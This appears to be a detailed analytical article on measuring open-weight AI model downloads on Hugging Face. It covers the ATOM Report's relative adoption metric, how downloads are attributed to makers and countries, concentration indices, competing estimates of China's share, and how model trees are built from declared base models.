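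*The ATOM Report* defends using imperfect counts because all the usage data it could find correlates strongly with downloads. The argument is fairly convincing for comparisons between large groups, such as American and Chinese models, but weaker for individual makers and models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2 percent of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter within about a month of its release, without a matching rise in downloads. Meta's models had disappeared from OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025, but Llama was still second in cumulative downloads in March 2026.

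### Comparing models of the same size and age

In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, had 32.9 million downloads between them. That was about as many as all the models of six other organisations, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral, according to *The ATOM Report*. Part of the explanation is cost, since almost any computer can run a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The report's Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, therefore compares each model with others of similar size at the same number of days after release:

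RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D(m, t) is the number of downloads that model *m* has gathered *t* days after its release. C₁₀(b, t) is the cut-off for the model's size group, or bucket, *b*. The ATOM project sets it at the tenth-highest download total among a pool of 20 leading models in the bucket, each measured *t* days after its own release. A score above 1 means that the new model is ahead of that total.

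The project uses the tenth most downloaded model because a few models have so many downloads that they would distort an average. In May 2026, the most downloaded model with 1 to 5 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, had 206.8 million downloads, while the tenth had 39.4 million.

The project sorts models into seven size buckets: under 1 billion parameters, 1–5 billion, 7–9 billion, 10–50 billion, 50–100 billion, 100–250 billion, and above 250 billion. It has a narrow 7–9 billion bucket because so many popular models are that size, and this bucket accounts for a third of all downloads the project tracks. A model with 6 billion parameters doesn't fit in any bucket. The project calculates scores 7, 14, 30, 60, 90, 180 and 365 days after release.

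Qwen3.5-4B had about 166,000 downloads after 7 days, when the cut-off was 24,000. Its published score, which is downloads divided by the cut-off, was 6.97 (the rounded figures give 6.9). By day 30 its downloads had grown more than fourteenfold to 2.4 million, but the cut-off had grown about twentyfold to 500,000, so the score fell to 4.8. By day 60 it was 4.09. The launch was strong, though DeepSeek OCR, in the same bucket, had scored 12.68 after 7 days.

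*The ATOM Report* publishes both the downloads and the scores of its example models, so dividing one by the other gives the approximate cut-offs for other buckets:

| Parameters | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 billion | 24,000 | 500,000 | 1.5 million | 3.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | 79,000 | 620,000 | 1.45 million | 1.45 million |
| 100–250 billion | 22,000 | 206,000 | 475,000 | 475,000 |
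| Above 250 billion | 61,000 | 218,000 | 730,000 | 1.1 million |

The report justifies the metric by noting that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. The cut-offs show no such gap in the first few months. After a week, the cut-off is higher for the largest models than for those with 1 to 5 billion parameters, and after 60 days the smaller models' cut-off is only about twice as high. The gap appears in lifetime totals, where the tenth-ranked model has 39.4 million downloads in the smaller bucket and 3.8 million in the largest. One plausible reason is that many people try a famous large model in its first week, while small models are gradually built into software that keeps downloading them.

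Size therefore affects the score more as a model gets older. After 7 days, Qwen3.5-4B and the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had almost the same number of downloads, about 165,000 each, and similar scores. After 30 days, the larger model had fewer downloads than the smaller one (1.5 million against 2.4 million) but a higher score (7.27 against 4.80).

The metric is most useful for showing whether interest lasts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and MiniMax M2.1, a 229-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company MiniMax, are in the same bucket:

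| Days after release | GPT-OSS 120B: downloads | RAM | MiniMax M2.1: downloads | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 429,000 | 19.19 | 93,000 | 4.16 |
| 14 | 788,000 | 10.18 | 195,000 | 2.52 |
| 30 | 2.7 million | 13.09 | 246,000 | 1.19 |
| 60 | 6.5 million | 13.68 | 323,000 | 0.68 |
| 90 | 10.3 million | 21.68 | 372,000 | 0.78 |

Between days 60 and 90, GPT-OSS 120B gained nearly 130,000 downloads a day and MiniMax M2.1 about 1,600, although both launches had looked successful after a week. RAM uses counts that still include automated traffic, so some of GPT-OSS 120B's lead may come from test pipelines and other software that loads the model repeatedly.

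### Where the metric can mislead

MiniMax M2.1's score rose from 0.68 to 0.78 between days 60 and 90, although its downloads had slowed, because the cut-off for its bucket stayed at about 475,000. Fewer reference models have a 90-day history than a 60-day one, so the tenth-highest total can fall if a popular young model drops out. When the total falls, *The ATOM Report* keeps the earlier, higher cut-off. This inflates the later score of every model in the bucket, including GPT-OSS 120B, whose score jumped from 13.68 to 21.68. The cut-off is also flat in the 10–50 billion bucket. The project expects the problem to fade as it collects more data.

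There are few large models, so a handful of makers can set the standard that the others are measured against. Of the ten most downloaded models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, four come from Mistral and four from Alibaba. A model's score also depends on where the boundaries between size buckets fall. With 22 billion more parameters, MiniMax M2.1 would have been in the top bucket, and the same downloads would have given it a score of about 1.5 after a week instead of 4.16.

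The buckets are also based on total parameters, even for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. Two models in the same bucket can therefore need very different amounts of computing power.

Developers often publish a model in several number formats, each in its own repository. The project adds up downloads across these repositories when it scores a new model, but its list of reference models seems to count them separately. Qwen3.5-397B has 6.4 million downloads in the table of scores at day 90, but only 3.8 million in the list, which is from the same quarter. If the cut-offs come from single repositories, new models with several formats have an unfair advantage.

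The reference set also changes every quarter, so the same number of downloads can produce different scores. In early September 2026, Interconnects' catalogue listed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with a score of 3.39 after 7 days and about 410,000 downloads, which implies a cut-off of roughly 121,000 downloads. If GLM-5.3 belongs in the top bucket, as its predecessor GLM-5 did, the cut-off had doubled since the second quarter, and the score would have been about 6.7 on the old baseline. Published scores should therefore include the baseline quarter as well as the model's age.

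Updating the baseline accounts for the rapid growth in downloads across the Hub. The project's cumulative total grew sixfold in the year to March 2026. A model released now gets its first month's downloads on a much busier Hub than a 2024 model did, and aligning the two by release date does not correct for that.

A low score can also be premature. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days and a score of 0.59, and *The ATOM Report* names it among the models that underperformed. But the report's list of the most downloaded models, dated 23 May 2026, puts DeepSeek V3.2 fourth in the top bucket with 16 million. The model had not yet reached 180 days, so it must have gained more than 15 million downloads in under three months. Either demand came late or automated software began to load the model in large numbers, and the score cannot show which.

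### Hugging Face's August 2026 figures

Hugging Face published its own figures on concentration, size and automated agents in *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, which Fortune dates to 14 August. These figures are raw counts, not corrected for repeats.

According to the report, 1.5 percent of repositories receive 99.2 percent of downloads. That is about 44,000 repositories, while the other 2.9 million share the remaining 0.8 percent. Downloads on the Hub are certainly very concentrated, but repeat requests probably exaggerate the concentration, since they seem to be most common among the leading models. Measured concentration also depends on the sample. Friedman calculated it among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026, and notes that the resulting shares do not describe the whole Hub.

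Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters accounted for 83 percent of all-time downloads, and models above 100 billion for 1 percent. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, notes that these figures cover only repositories that declare a parameter count. Only 23.6 percent of models in Longpre and colleagues' data had a usable recorded size, so the researchers estimated most of the others from file sizes. The gap in size data is smaller when measured by downloads. After filling in missing sizes by hand, the Hugging Face blog analysis covered models with 78 percent of the Hub's downloads.

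The blog analysis put the share of models under 1 billion parameters at 92.5 percent in October 2025. That figure covers only the top 50 makers, so it can't be used to show that small models lost ground over the next ten months. Recent downloads do lean slightly towards larger models. Models above 70 billion parameters accounted for 3 percent of downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻.

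The 83 percent figure is also a poor guide to which chatbots people prefer, because most very small models do a single job, such as classifying text or matching a search to a document. In the blog analysis, models that encode text for such purposes accounted for more than 45 percent of the top 50 makers' downloads, while models that generate text as a chatbot does accounted for 9.5 percent. *The ATOM Report* is more useful for readers interested in chatbots because it covers only generative language models. Among these, the most popular size is 7 to 9 billion parameters, and about three quarters of downloads go to models below 10 billion.

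The August report was also the first to cover coding agents, AI programs that write and run code for a user and may fetch models as part of a task. When an agent uses Hugging Face's download software, the request carries a label with the agent's name. Hugging Face publishes each agent's monthly share of this labelled traffic in a dataset called *Agent Usage on the Hugging Face Hub*. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 67.8 percent in April, 6.4 percent in May and 44.4 percent in July, according to The AI Wire. OpenAI's Codex rose from 10.4 percent in April to 20.8 percent in July. Such large, rapid swings could reflect changes in labelling as well as changes in use. Unidentified agents made up more than a third of the traffic in June and nearly a quarter in July.

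The dataset gives shares but not monthly totals, so analysts cannot use it to subtract agent traffic from a download count. Agent traffic still appears to be small. Hugging Face describes the labelled traffic as tens of millions of requests so far, including searches and uploads. Even if all of them had been downloads, they would be less than a tenth of the 1.55 billion downloads that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 received in seven months. The true number of agent requests is higher, because requests from agents that fetch files with other software are not labelled.

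It isn't clear that analysts should remove agent traffic. An engineer who asks Claude Code to find and fine-tune a speech model wants that model as much as someone who downloads it by hand. But an agent that starts a fresh machine for every attempt may download the same model fifty times in an afternoon. Counting one download per user per day would handle both cases if the agent logs in with the engineer's account, since the two would then count as one user.

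## Crediting downloads to makers and countries

Model hubs count downloads by repository, but most published shares are for companies or countries. To calculate those shares, an analyst has to decide who made each model, where that maker is based, and which models to include. Published estimates of China's share of open-weight downloads range from 17 to 56 percent, largely because analysts make these decisions differently, and partly because only some remove repeat downloads.

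### Uploader or original maker

Suppose a model hub records 1,000 downloads in a month. Fjord Lab, a Norwegian company, made a model called Heron, and Rio Lab, a Brazilian company, made a rival model called Plover.

| Repository | Uploader | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | Fjord Lab, Norway | 300 |
| Heron in GGUF format | Packhouse, an online volunteer group | 400 |
| Heron-Tales, a fine-tune | a private individual | 100 |
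| Plover | Rio Lab, Brazil | 200 |

If downloads are credited to the uploader, Packhouse leads with 40 percent, although it has never trained a model. If they are credited to the maker of the original weights, Fjord Lab gets the downloads of all three Heron repositories, which brings its share to 80 percent.

Longpre and colleagues call the second method recursive attribution, and the 2026 revision of their paper gives the exact rule. The analyst traces the downloaded model to its parent, then to the parent's parent, and so on, and credits the maker of the first model with no known parent. If a model lists several parents, the analyst follows only the first. If a model's parent is undocumented or no longer public, that model's uploader gets the credit.

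Credit for a merged model can depend on the order in which its uploader lists the parents, which may be arbitrary. Missing parents are probably a bigger problem. Longpre and colleagues' hand-checked record of parents covers only their sample of 2,875 popular models, so about half of deduplicated downloads fall outside it. When a copy's parent is unknown, the repackager keeps the credit, so even figures that trace credit back through successive parents tend to understate the original makers' downloads.

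The better method depends on the question. Crediting uploaders shows whose files people receive, which matters if a repackager might tamper with the weights. Recursive attribution shows whose training work people depend on. Some models don't fit either method well. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training a Llama model further on the output of its own R1 model. Its downloads are credited to China if they go to the uploader, but to the United States under recursive attribution.

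Longpre and colleagues use both methods in one paper. Their rankings evidently credit uploaders, since the leader for the latest year, with 16.4 percent of downloads, is the community account of LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers. Their charts of shares over time use recursive attribution. Germany has only 0.4 percent of downloads in the latest year's ranking, but they name it as a prominent contributor in the recursive chart, probably because many popular image models build on German originals, such as the first Stable Diffusion from the research group CompVis.

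### Headquarters, online groups and unaffiliated users

Longpre and colleagues manually assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters. They classed organisations that exist mainly online, or have no main base in one country, as "International/Online". To protect privacy, they did not assign individuals to countries and grouped them as unaffiliated users.

In the invented market, Packhouse would be classed as international/online and the maker of Heron-Tales as an unaffiliated user. The same 1,000 downloads would give Norway a share of 30 percent by uploader, 60 percent by uploader if the analyst left out the half with no country, and 80 percent with recursive attribution.

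In the real data, more than half of downloads also have no country. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues credit 33.8 percent of downloads to unaffiliated users and 23.8 percent to international or online groups. That leaves 42.4 percent for all countries, including 17.1 percent for China and 15.8 percent for the United States. One account can determine a smaller country's position. Britain's 3.6 percent matches the share of the account stable-diffusion, and India's 3.4 percent matches that of strangerzonehf, so one uploader probably accounts for almost all of each country's downloads.

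*The ATOM Report* also classifies organisations by headquarters but has no unassigned category. It tracks about 1,500 language models from known organisations and places each in the United States, China or Europe. At least two placements are questionable. It counts AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, as American, and Hugging Face, which is based in New York, as European. Neither has enough downloads to change the regional totals much.

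The location of a maker's headquarters doesn't show where the people who download its models live. If Chinese makers account for 40 percent of downloads, the share of downloads going to China could be higher or lower. Hugging Face, which can see where requests come from, reports that models are typically most used in the regions where they were developed.

The result also depends on which models are counted. Longpre and colleagues count models of every kind, including search and image recognition models, many of which are American. The ATOM project leaves those out because they can dominate download figures while having little effect on technological progress. It counts only language models released since ChatGPT, a category in which Chinese makers are especially strong.

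### Two measures of concentration

Longpre and colleagues measure how far a few makers dominate the market with two indices from economics. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of all market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares written as fractions, a monopoly scores 1 and *n* equal makers score 1/*n*. Economists often use percentages instead, which puts a monopoly at 10,000. In the invented market, the HHI by uploader is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. With recursive attribution it is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so changing the attribution method alone more than doubles the HHI.

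The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all participants. It compares every maker's downloads with every other's:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of downloads for maker *i*, and x̄ is the average across makers. A score of 0 means that all makers have the same number of downloads, and a score near 1 means that one maker has almost all of them. The four uploaders have 400, 300, 200 and 100 downloads. The differences within the six possible pairs add up to 1,000, or 2,000 when each pair is counted in both directions. Dividing 2,000 by 2 × 4² × 250 = 8,000 gives a score of 0.25.

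With recursive attribution, Fjord Lab has 800 downloads and Rio Lab 200. The Gini coefficient is 0.30, hardly higher than before, because the two uploaders who lost their credit have dropped out of the calculation. If the analyst keeps them in with zero downloads each, the coefficient is 0.65. The result depends heavily on how many makers with few or no downloads the sample includes. On a hub where most repositories have very few downloads, the Gini coefficient will be high however downloads are split among the leaders. The HHI is better for tracking the leaders, because squaring the shares makes small ones negligible.

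A national HHI also depends on how the analyst treats downloads not credited to any country. If unaffiliated users and international groups count as two countries, Longpre and colleagues' download shares for the latest year give an HHI of about 0.23. These two categories contribute three quarters of that, although each combines many separate people or organisations.

### Makers' shares from 2020 to 2025

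Longpre and colleagues divide the Hub's history into three periods. In the first, before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40 and 60 percent of downloads, and the United States had more than 60 percent. Most downloads were of small models that encode or classify text. The paper gives the HHI in 2021 "at the national and developer level" as about 0.3 and 0.6. These values are probably swapped, because a country with more than 60 percent of downloads alone adds more than 0.36 to the national index.

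The second period began with the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and lasted until early 2024. Diffusion models, the type Stable Diffusion belongs to, rose from under 1 percent of downloads to 20 percent within about a year. Thousands of hobbyists published adapters for particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to makers outside the top 20 grew from about 20 percent to more than 50 percent, and concentration fell sharply.

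In the third period, from late 2024, DeepSeek and Qwen became the leading original makers and together accounted for 14 percent of the latest year's downloads. Concentration among models, makers and countries rose again in 2025. The 2026 revision repeats the analysis with a six-month age limit instead of the usual one-year limit, and again with no limit. The renewed concentration appears in both cases, so it doesn't depend on the one-year limit.

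Over the same years, companies lost almost half their share of downloads:

| Type of maker | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Community groups | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Three quarters of the fall in companies' share of downloads had happened by 2023, before the rise of DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face's spring report misleadingly describes these figures as industry's share of "overall development". They are shares of downloads among popular models, and the downloads appear to be credited to uploaders. If a hobbyist quantises a company's model, downloads of that copy would count for the hobbyist, even though the company trained the model.

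Repackagers also grew quickly. Longpre and colleagues put the combined share of LM Studio's community account, Comfy and MLX Community at "over 22%" of the latest year's downloads, though the individual shares in their ranking (16.4, 5.4 and 2.6 percent) add up to 24.4 percent. Deduplication helps explain why the combined share is so high. In *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) point out that someone using LM Studio needs to download a model only once. Removing other software's repeat downloads therefore raises LM Studio's share.

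### Totals for regions and model families

*The ATOM Report* gives cumulative downloads since November 2023 for the language models it tracks:

| Region | By March 2025 | By March 2026 | Added in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 1.05 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 546 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 98 million |
| Total | 339 million | 2.04 billion | 1.70 billion |

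The regional HHI calculated from these totals rises from 0.39 to 0.45, so the ATOM data also show growing concentration, though with a different leader. The United States had 52 percent of the total in March 2025, and China had 56 percent a year later.

Alibaba's Qwen had 942.1 million downloads by March 2026, or 82 percent of the Chinese total. Without Qwen, China would have about 208 million, less than half of the 476.0 million for Meta's Llama alone. Qwen had overtaken Llama only in September 2025, when each had about 325 million. In January 2026, DeepSeek passed Mistral, the French company that led the field in 2023, with 128.2 million downloads against 124.3 million.

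The report's lists of the most downloaded models in each size group are more recent, from 23 May 2026. The 27 Qwen models on them together have 1.32 billion downloads, and the 16 Llama models have 537 million. The seven Mistral models have 132 million, and the two OpenAI models, released the previous summer, have 106 million. Each family's full total must be higher, because the lists include only ten models per size group.

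These totals are less precise than they look. Praas and colleagues report that users downloaded Llama 3.1 and 3.2 more than 500 million times in 2025. That is more than *The ATOM Report* counts for all Llama models from November 2023 to March 2026, although both use public download data. The ATOM project removed spikes from its older data, which may explain part of the difference. Praas and colleagues may also have counted copies that other accounts uploaded.

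### Four figures for China's share

Four widely circulated estimates of China's share measure different things. The lowest, 17.1 percent, is from Longpre and colleagues' paper. The paper's public dashboard gives 44.2 percent for 2025, according to a table reproduced in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Praas and colleagues, using the same dashboard in mid-December, reported "over 45%". Hugging Face's spring report attributes 41 percent of downloads "in the past year" to Chinese models. daily.dev's summary of that report, *China is winning the open source AI race*, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5 percent. The ATOM totals give 56 percent.

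| Estimate | Downloads credited to China | Total used for comparison | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1%, Longpre and colleagues | one per user, model and day, for new models from organisations based in China | the same count for all new models, including those without a country | August 2024 to August 2025 |
| 44.2%, dashboard, in The Decoder | public count for Chinese models in their first year | the same count for all models, about 6.1 billion | 2025 |
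| 41%, Hugging Face | "Chinese models", not defined further | not defined | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| 56%, *The ATOM Report* | public count, partly filtered, for listed language models from Chinese organisations | the same count for listed models from China, the US and Europe, 2.04 billion | November 2023 to March 2026, cumulative |

The Decoder attributes the 44 percent to the paper, but the paper's figure is 17.1 percent. It also cites the paper's finding that DeepSeek and Qwen had 14 percent of downloads. Readers could easily conclude that the two companies make up a third of the Chinese total, when in the paper's data they make up more than four fifths.

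Two calculations make the estimates easier to compare. One excludes downloads not credited to any country. The other divides China's share by America's, which gives the same ratio whether or not the total includes those downloads.

| Estimate | China | US | No country | China's share without those | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 17.1% | 15.8% | 57.6% | 40% | 1.08 |
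| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | unknown | unknown | 1.12 |
| Dashboard, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 21.1% | 56% | 1.58 |
| *The ATOM Report*, cumulative | 56% | 35% | left out | 56% | 1.59 |
| *The ATOM Report*, year to March 2026 | 62% | 32% | left out | 62% | 1.93 |

If downloads without a country are left out, the dashboard and the ATOM totals agree, with China at 56 percent and the United States at 35 percent. The match is partly luck, because the dashboard covers all kinds of models in a single year, while the ATOM totals cover language models over more than two years. Still, it shows that the figures of 44 and 56 percent for China are compatible.

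The same step raises Longpre and colleagues' figure from 17 to 40 percent, still 16 points below the dashboard's. Repeat downloads are the most likely reason for the rest of the gap, though the periods also differ. Automatic reloading by software seems to inflate the counts for Chinese models more than for American ones, at least among models less than a year old. It inflates both more than the counts for the copies and adapters that individuals and online groups publish. These two kinds of publisher together have 57.6 percent of deduplicated downloads but only 21.1 percent of the public count.

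It is unclear which downloads Hugging Face's 41 percent is based on. The Chinese and American shares leave only 22.5 percent for everyone else, yet in the same report Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads over four years to individuals and groups without a clear base. Hugging Face may have left those downloads out, in which case its figures nearly match Longpre and colleagues' 40 percent for China and 37 percent for the United States. Or it may have used the public counts without an age limit, which would add many downloads of old American models. Both explanations are plausible, so anyone quoting the 41 percent should note this uncertainty.

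The last row of the table best shows how the sample affects China's share, because it covers almost the same twelve months as Hugging Face's estimate. China has 62 percent of that year's downloads among the ATOM project's chosen language models, compared with 41 percent in Hugging Face's broader data.

Every estimate puts Chinese organisations ahead of American ones over the latest year it covers, and China's share has risen quickly. In Longpre and colleagues' data, China has 6.3 percent of all-time downloads but 17.1 percent of downloads of recent models. The American share has fallen far below its level before late 2022 in both of their datasets. China's position depends on very few companies. DeepSeek and Qwen account for 83 percent of China's deduplicated downloads, and Qwen alone accounts for 82 percent of its ATOM total.

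The size of China's lead varies much more, from 8 percent above the American figure to almost double it. The smallest lead is only 1.3 percent of deduplicated downloads, and 57.6 percent of those downloads aren't assigned to a country. The United States would be ahead if American models accounted for slightly more of the unassigned downloads than Chinese models did. Recursive attribution could shift the result toward either country, because repackagers copy models from both.

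Chinese models account for most open-weight model downloads only if the analyst leaves out downloads not credited to any country and uses data that has not been deduplicated. Whether China leads in all-time downloads also depends on the sample. China leads among the ATOM project's language models since November 2023, but in Longpre and colleagues' all-time figures, which go back to 2020, the United States has 27.5 percent and China has 6.3 percent.

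### The claim of 3 billion Qwen downloads

Fortune's article on the 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months attributes the number of Qwen models and derivatives to an emailed statement from Alibaba. Its comparison figures for 2026, 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta, come from Hugging Face's August report. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, also attributes the 3 billion to Hugging Face.

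*Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) contradicts both accounts. This China Daily article, republished by the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, says that Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on the Hub in 2026, a figure that covers about seven months. It describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, including the Chinese hub ModelScope.

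The China Daily version fits the other data better. By the ATOM project's count, Qwen had at most 789 million downloads before 2026. Adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion gives up to 2.8 billion on the Hub, which leaves a modest number for other platforms in a total of just over 3 billion. For the six-month version to be true, other platforms would have needed more than 950 million downloads in half a year. That is possible, but none of the three articles gives a ModelScope figure that would support it.

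The comparison with Google and Meta should also use Qwen's lower number, because the Google and Meta figures cover only the Hub. With that number, Qwen had 4.9 times as many downloads as Google and 9 times as many as Meta. Using 3 billion would give 7 and 13 times. All of these public counts include repeat downloads. Over the same seven months, the search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone had about three quarters as many downloads as the whole Qwen family.

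## Building a model tree from declared parents

Analysts need to know which model an uploader started from, both to credit a copy to its original maker and to count the models that developers have built on Qwen or Llama. The main public record is what uploaders declare in their model cards. Together, these declarations form a model tree, a graph that links a base model to its derivatives, their derivatives and so on. Some declarations are missing or wrong, so the tree usually omits some derivatives.

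### How uploaders declare a parent

The metadata at the top of a model card has a field called `base_model`. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a help page, it takes either one repository name or a list of several. A second field, `base_model_relation`, gives the type of relationship. If Fjord Lab, the invented maker of Heron, uploaded a GGUF copy of its model, the card would include these lines:

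```
base_model: fjord-lab/Heron
base_model_relation: quantized
```

The Hub recognises four relations: `finetune`, `adapter`, `quantized` and `merge`. If the uploader doesn't specify the relation, the Hub infers it. For a merge, the uploader lists two or more parents. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises makers to put quantised versions in a separate repository and declare the original as their parent, so a maker's own quantised copies also appear in the tree as derivatives.

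The Hub then converts the fields into tags, which its API returns with each model. A fine-tune of Heron would have the tags `base_model:fjord-lab/Heron` and `base_model:finetune:fjord-lab/Heron`.

Using one field for every kind of parent can cause confusion. A user who wanted a separate field for the original model raised this with Hugging Face employee julien-c in *Add base_model*, a discussion on a model's page. julien-c replied that the company had chosen to use `base_model` for fine-tunes, merges and quantised copies, and had considered a finer classification but not built one. If a repackager quantises a merge and reuses its model card unedited, the field still names the merge's parents, so the copy appears in the tree as the merge's sibling instead of its child.

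Many software libraries fill in the metadata automatically when they upload a model. This probably produces more declarations than people would write by hand, but some are useless. For example, the declared parent of some adapters is a folder under `/cache/models/` on the machine that trained them, which outsiders can't look up.

### Turning tags into a graph

An analyst who already takes daily snapshots of the Hub has most of the necessary data. The rest of the work has five steps:

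1. From a snapshot of the full model list, take each model's tags, licence and creation date.
2. For every tag that gives both a relation and a parent, write one row with the parent, the child and the relation. Use the shorter tag only when the longer one is missing, or most links will count twice.
3. Standardise the relations. The March 2025 copy of the Hub's figures, *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, has 11 different values in this column, although the Hub defines only four.
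4. Look up every parent that isn't in the list. If its owner has renamed it, the Hub normally redirects to the new name, which should replace the old one. If it is deleted or private, keep an empty placeholder.
5. Remove any link from a model to itself, and search for loops. No model can be its own ancestor, so a loop means that at least one declaration is wrong.

The placeholder in the fourth step keeps models with the same missing parent grouped together. If ten fine-tunes list the same deleted parent, they are still siblings, and a flaw in that parent may affect all ten. Without the placeholder, the tree would show them as ten unrelated models.

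Uploaders can edit a model card at any time, so a model tree also needs a snapshot date. Keeping the old tags makes it possible to check whether a model's declared parent has changed since the last snapshot.

### Measures on a seven-model tree

Suppose that the hospital and the law firm from the earlier example publish their work on Heron, and that other people build on it. The family then has seven models:

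| Model | Declared parent | Relation | Children | Descendants | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | none | none | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Heron-GGUF | Heron | quantized | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Legal-Adapter | Heron | adapter | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heron-Clinic | Heron | finetune | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Clinic-GGUF | Heron-Clinic | quantized | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Clinic-Notes | Heron-Clinic | finetune | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Notes-GGUF | Clinic-Notes | quantized | 0 | 0 | 3 |

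A model's children are the models that name it as their parent. Its descendants are its children, their children, and so on. A model's depth is the number of links between it and the root, which here is Heron. If Heron's weights have a flaw, all six descendants may inherit it, but a search for models that name Heron as their parent finds only its three children.

Two trees of the same size can have very different shapes. In one, everybody builds directly on the original, while in the other each developer builds on the previous developer's work. Structural virality, a measure from research on how posts spread online, distinguishes them by the average distance between pairs of models:

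ν = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models, and dᵢⱼ is the number of links on the path between models *i* and *j*, in either direction. The double sum and n(n − 1) both count each pair twice.

A quick way to add up the distances between all pairs of models in a tree is to count the paths that use each link and sum the counts. Removing a link splits the tree into two groups, and the path between two models uses that link only if they are in different groups. The link between Heron and Heron-Clinic separates four models from three, so it lies on 4 × 3 = 12 paths. The link between Heron-Clinic and Clinic-Notes separates two models from five, so it lies on 10. Each of the other four links separates one model from six, so each lies on 6 paths, for a total of 24. The distances therefore add up to 46. Seven models make 21 pairs, so the structural virality is 46 / 21, or about 2.19.

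If all six derivatives were children of Heron, the score would be 1.71. A single chain of seven models would score 2.67. In a large family where nearly every derivative is built directly on the original, the score is close to 2, and a list of the original's children is nearly complete. A high score means that most derivatives are further down the tree and missing from that list.

### How merges complicate the tree

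Suppose someone merges Legal-Adapter with Clinic-Notes. The new model, Heron-Duo, has two parents, so the family is now a directed acyclic graph instead of a tree. In this kind of graph, a model can have any number of parents but can't be its own ancestor.

Several of the measures need more care when a model has more than one parent. Heron-Duo's depth is 2 through the adapter and 3 through Clinic-Notes, so the analyst has to choose between the shortest and the longest route. Heron has seven descendants, but counting them branch by branch gives eight because Heron-Duo appears in two branches. Collecting the names in a set avoids the double count. The quick method for structural virality also fails, because removing one link may no longer split the family in two.

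Laufer and colleagues leave merges out when they compare related models. When they measure depth and structural virality, they include merges but keep only the first parent that the uploader lists. That is reasonable for describing the overall shape of the Hub, but not for tracing obligations. If the model card for Heron-Duo lists Clinic-Notes first, the adapter is dropped from Heron-Duo's ancestry, along with any conditions the law firm attached to it.

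A merge can also join two previously separate families. Laufer and colleagues found merges much rarer than other derivatives, but suggest that if they become more popular, nearly every model on the Hub could end up in one connected network. Knowing that a model belongs to that network would then tell an analyst almost nothing about it, so the analyst would have to look only at the model's ancestors.

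### The shape of real families

Laufer and colleagues' data covers 1.86 million models and contains 191,072 fine-tuning links. Counting only these links, 40,922 fine-tunes have a grandparent and 10,965 have a great-grandparent. So about four in five fine-tunes with a declared parent are only one step from the top of their recorded lineage. Low structural virality in many of the families also suggests that most developers build directly on a well-known original.

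IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model, is an exception. Its tree has five generations, made up of the original and 146 derivatives. Only 18 of the derivatives are children of the original, five fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies. Two of the fine-tunes have children of their own, and the remaining 128 models descend from those two. If IBM found a serious flaw in the original and warned only the people who had built on it directly, it would reach the makers of 18 of the 146 derivatives.

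The deepest chains in the data have nearly 40 generations. Tracing the last model in such a chain back to its origin requires every declaration to be correct. If each declaration independently had a 95 percent chance of being correct, all 40 would be correct about 13 percent of the time. The depth is also uncertain when a chain includes a merge, because the researchers followed only the first parent.

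Some closely related models don't share a tree. Makers often release a model in several sizes, each with its own repository and no declared parent, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are the roots of separate trees. If a flaw comes from training data that both sizes share, an analyst has to search both trees to find the affected models.

The model with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. A ranking of makers by number of derivatives can therefore change a lot if it covers only language models.

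### Siblings more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues also tested whether related models resemble each other. They scored the similarity of pairs of models from 0 to 1 by comparing the terms in their metadata, giving rare terms more weight. Members of the same family were much more similar than random pairs. However, two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to their parent.

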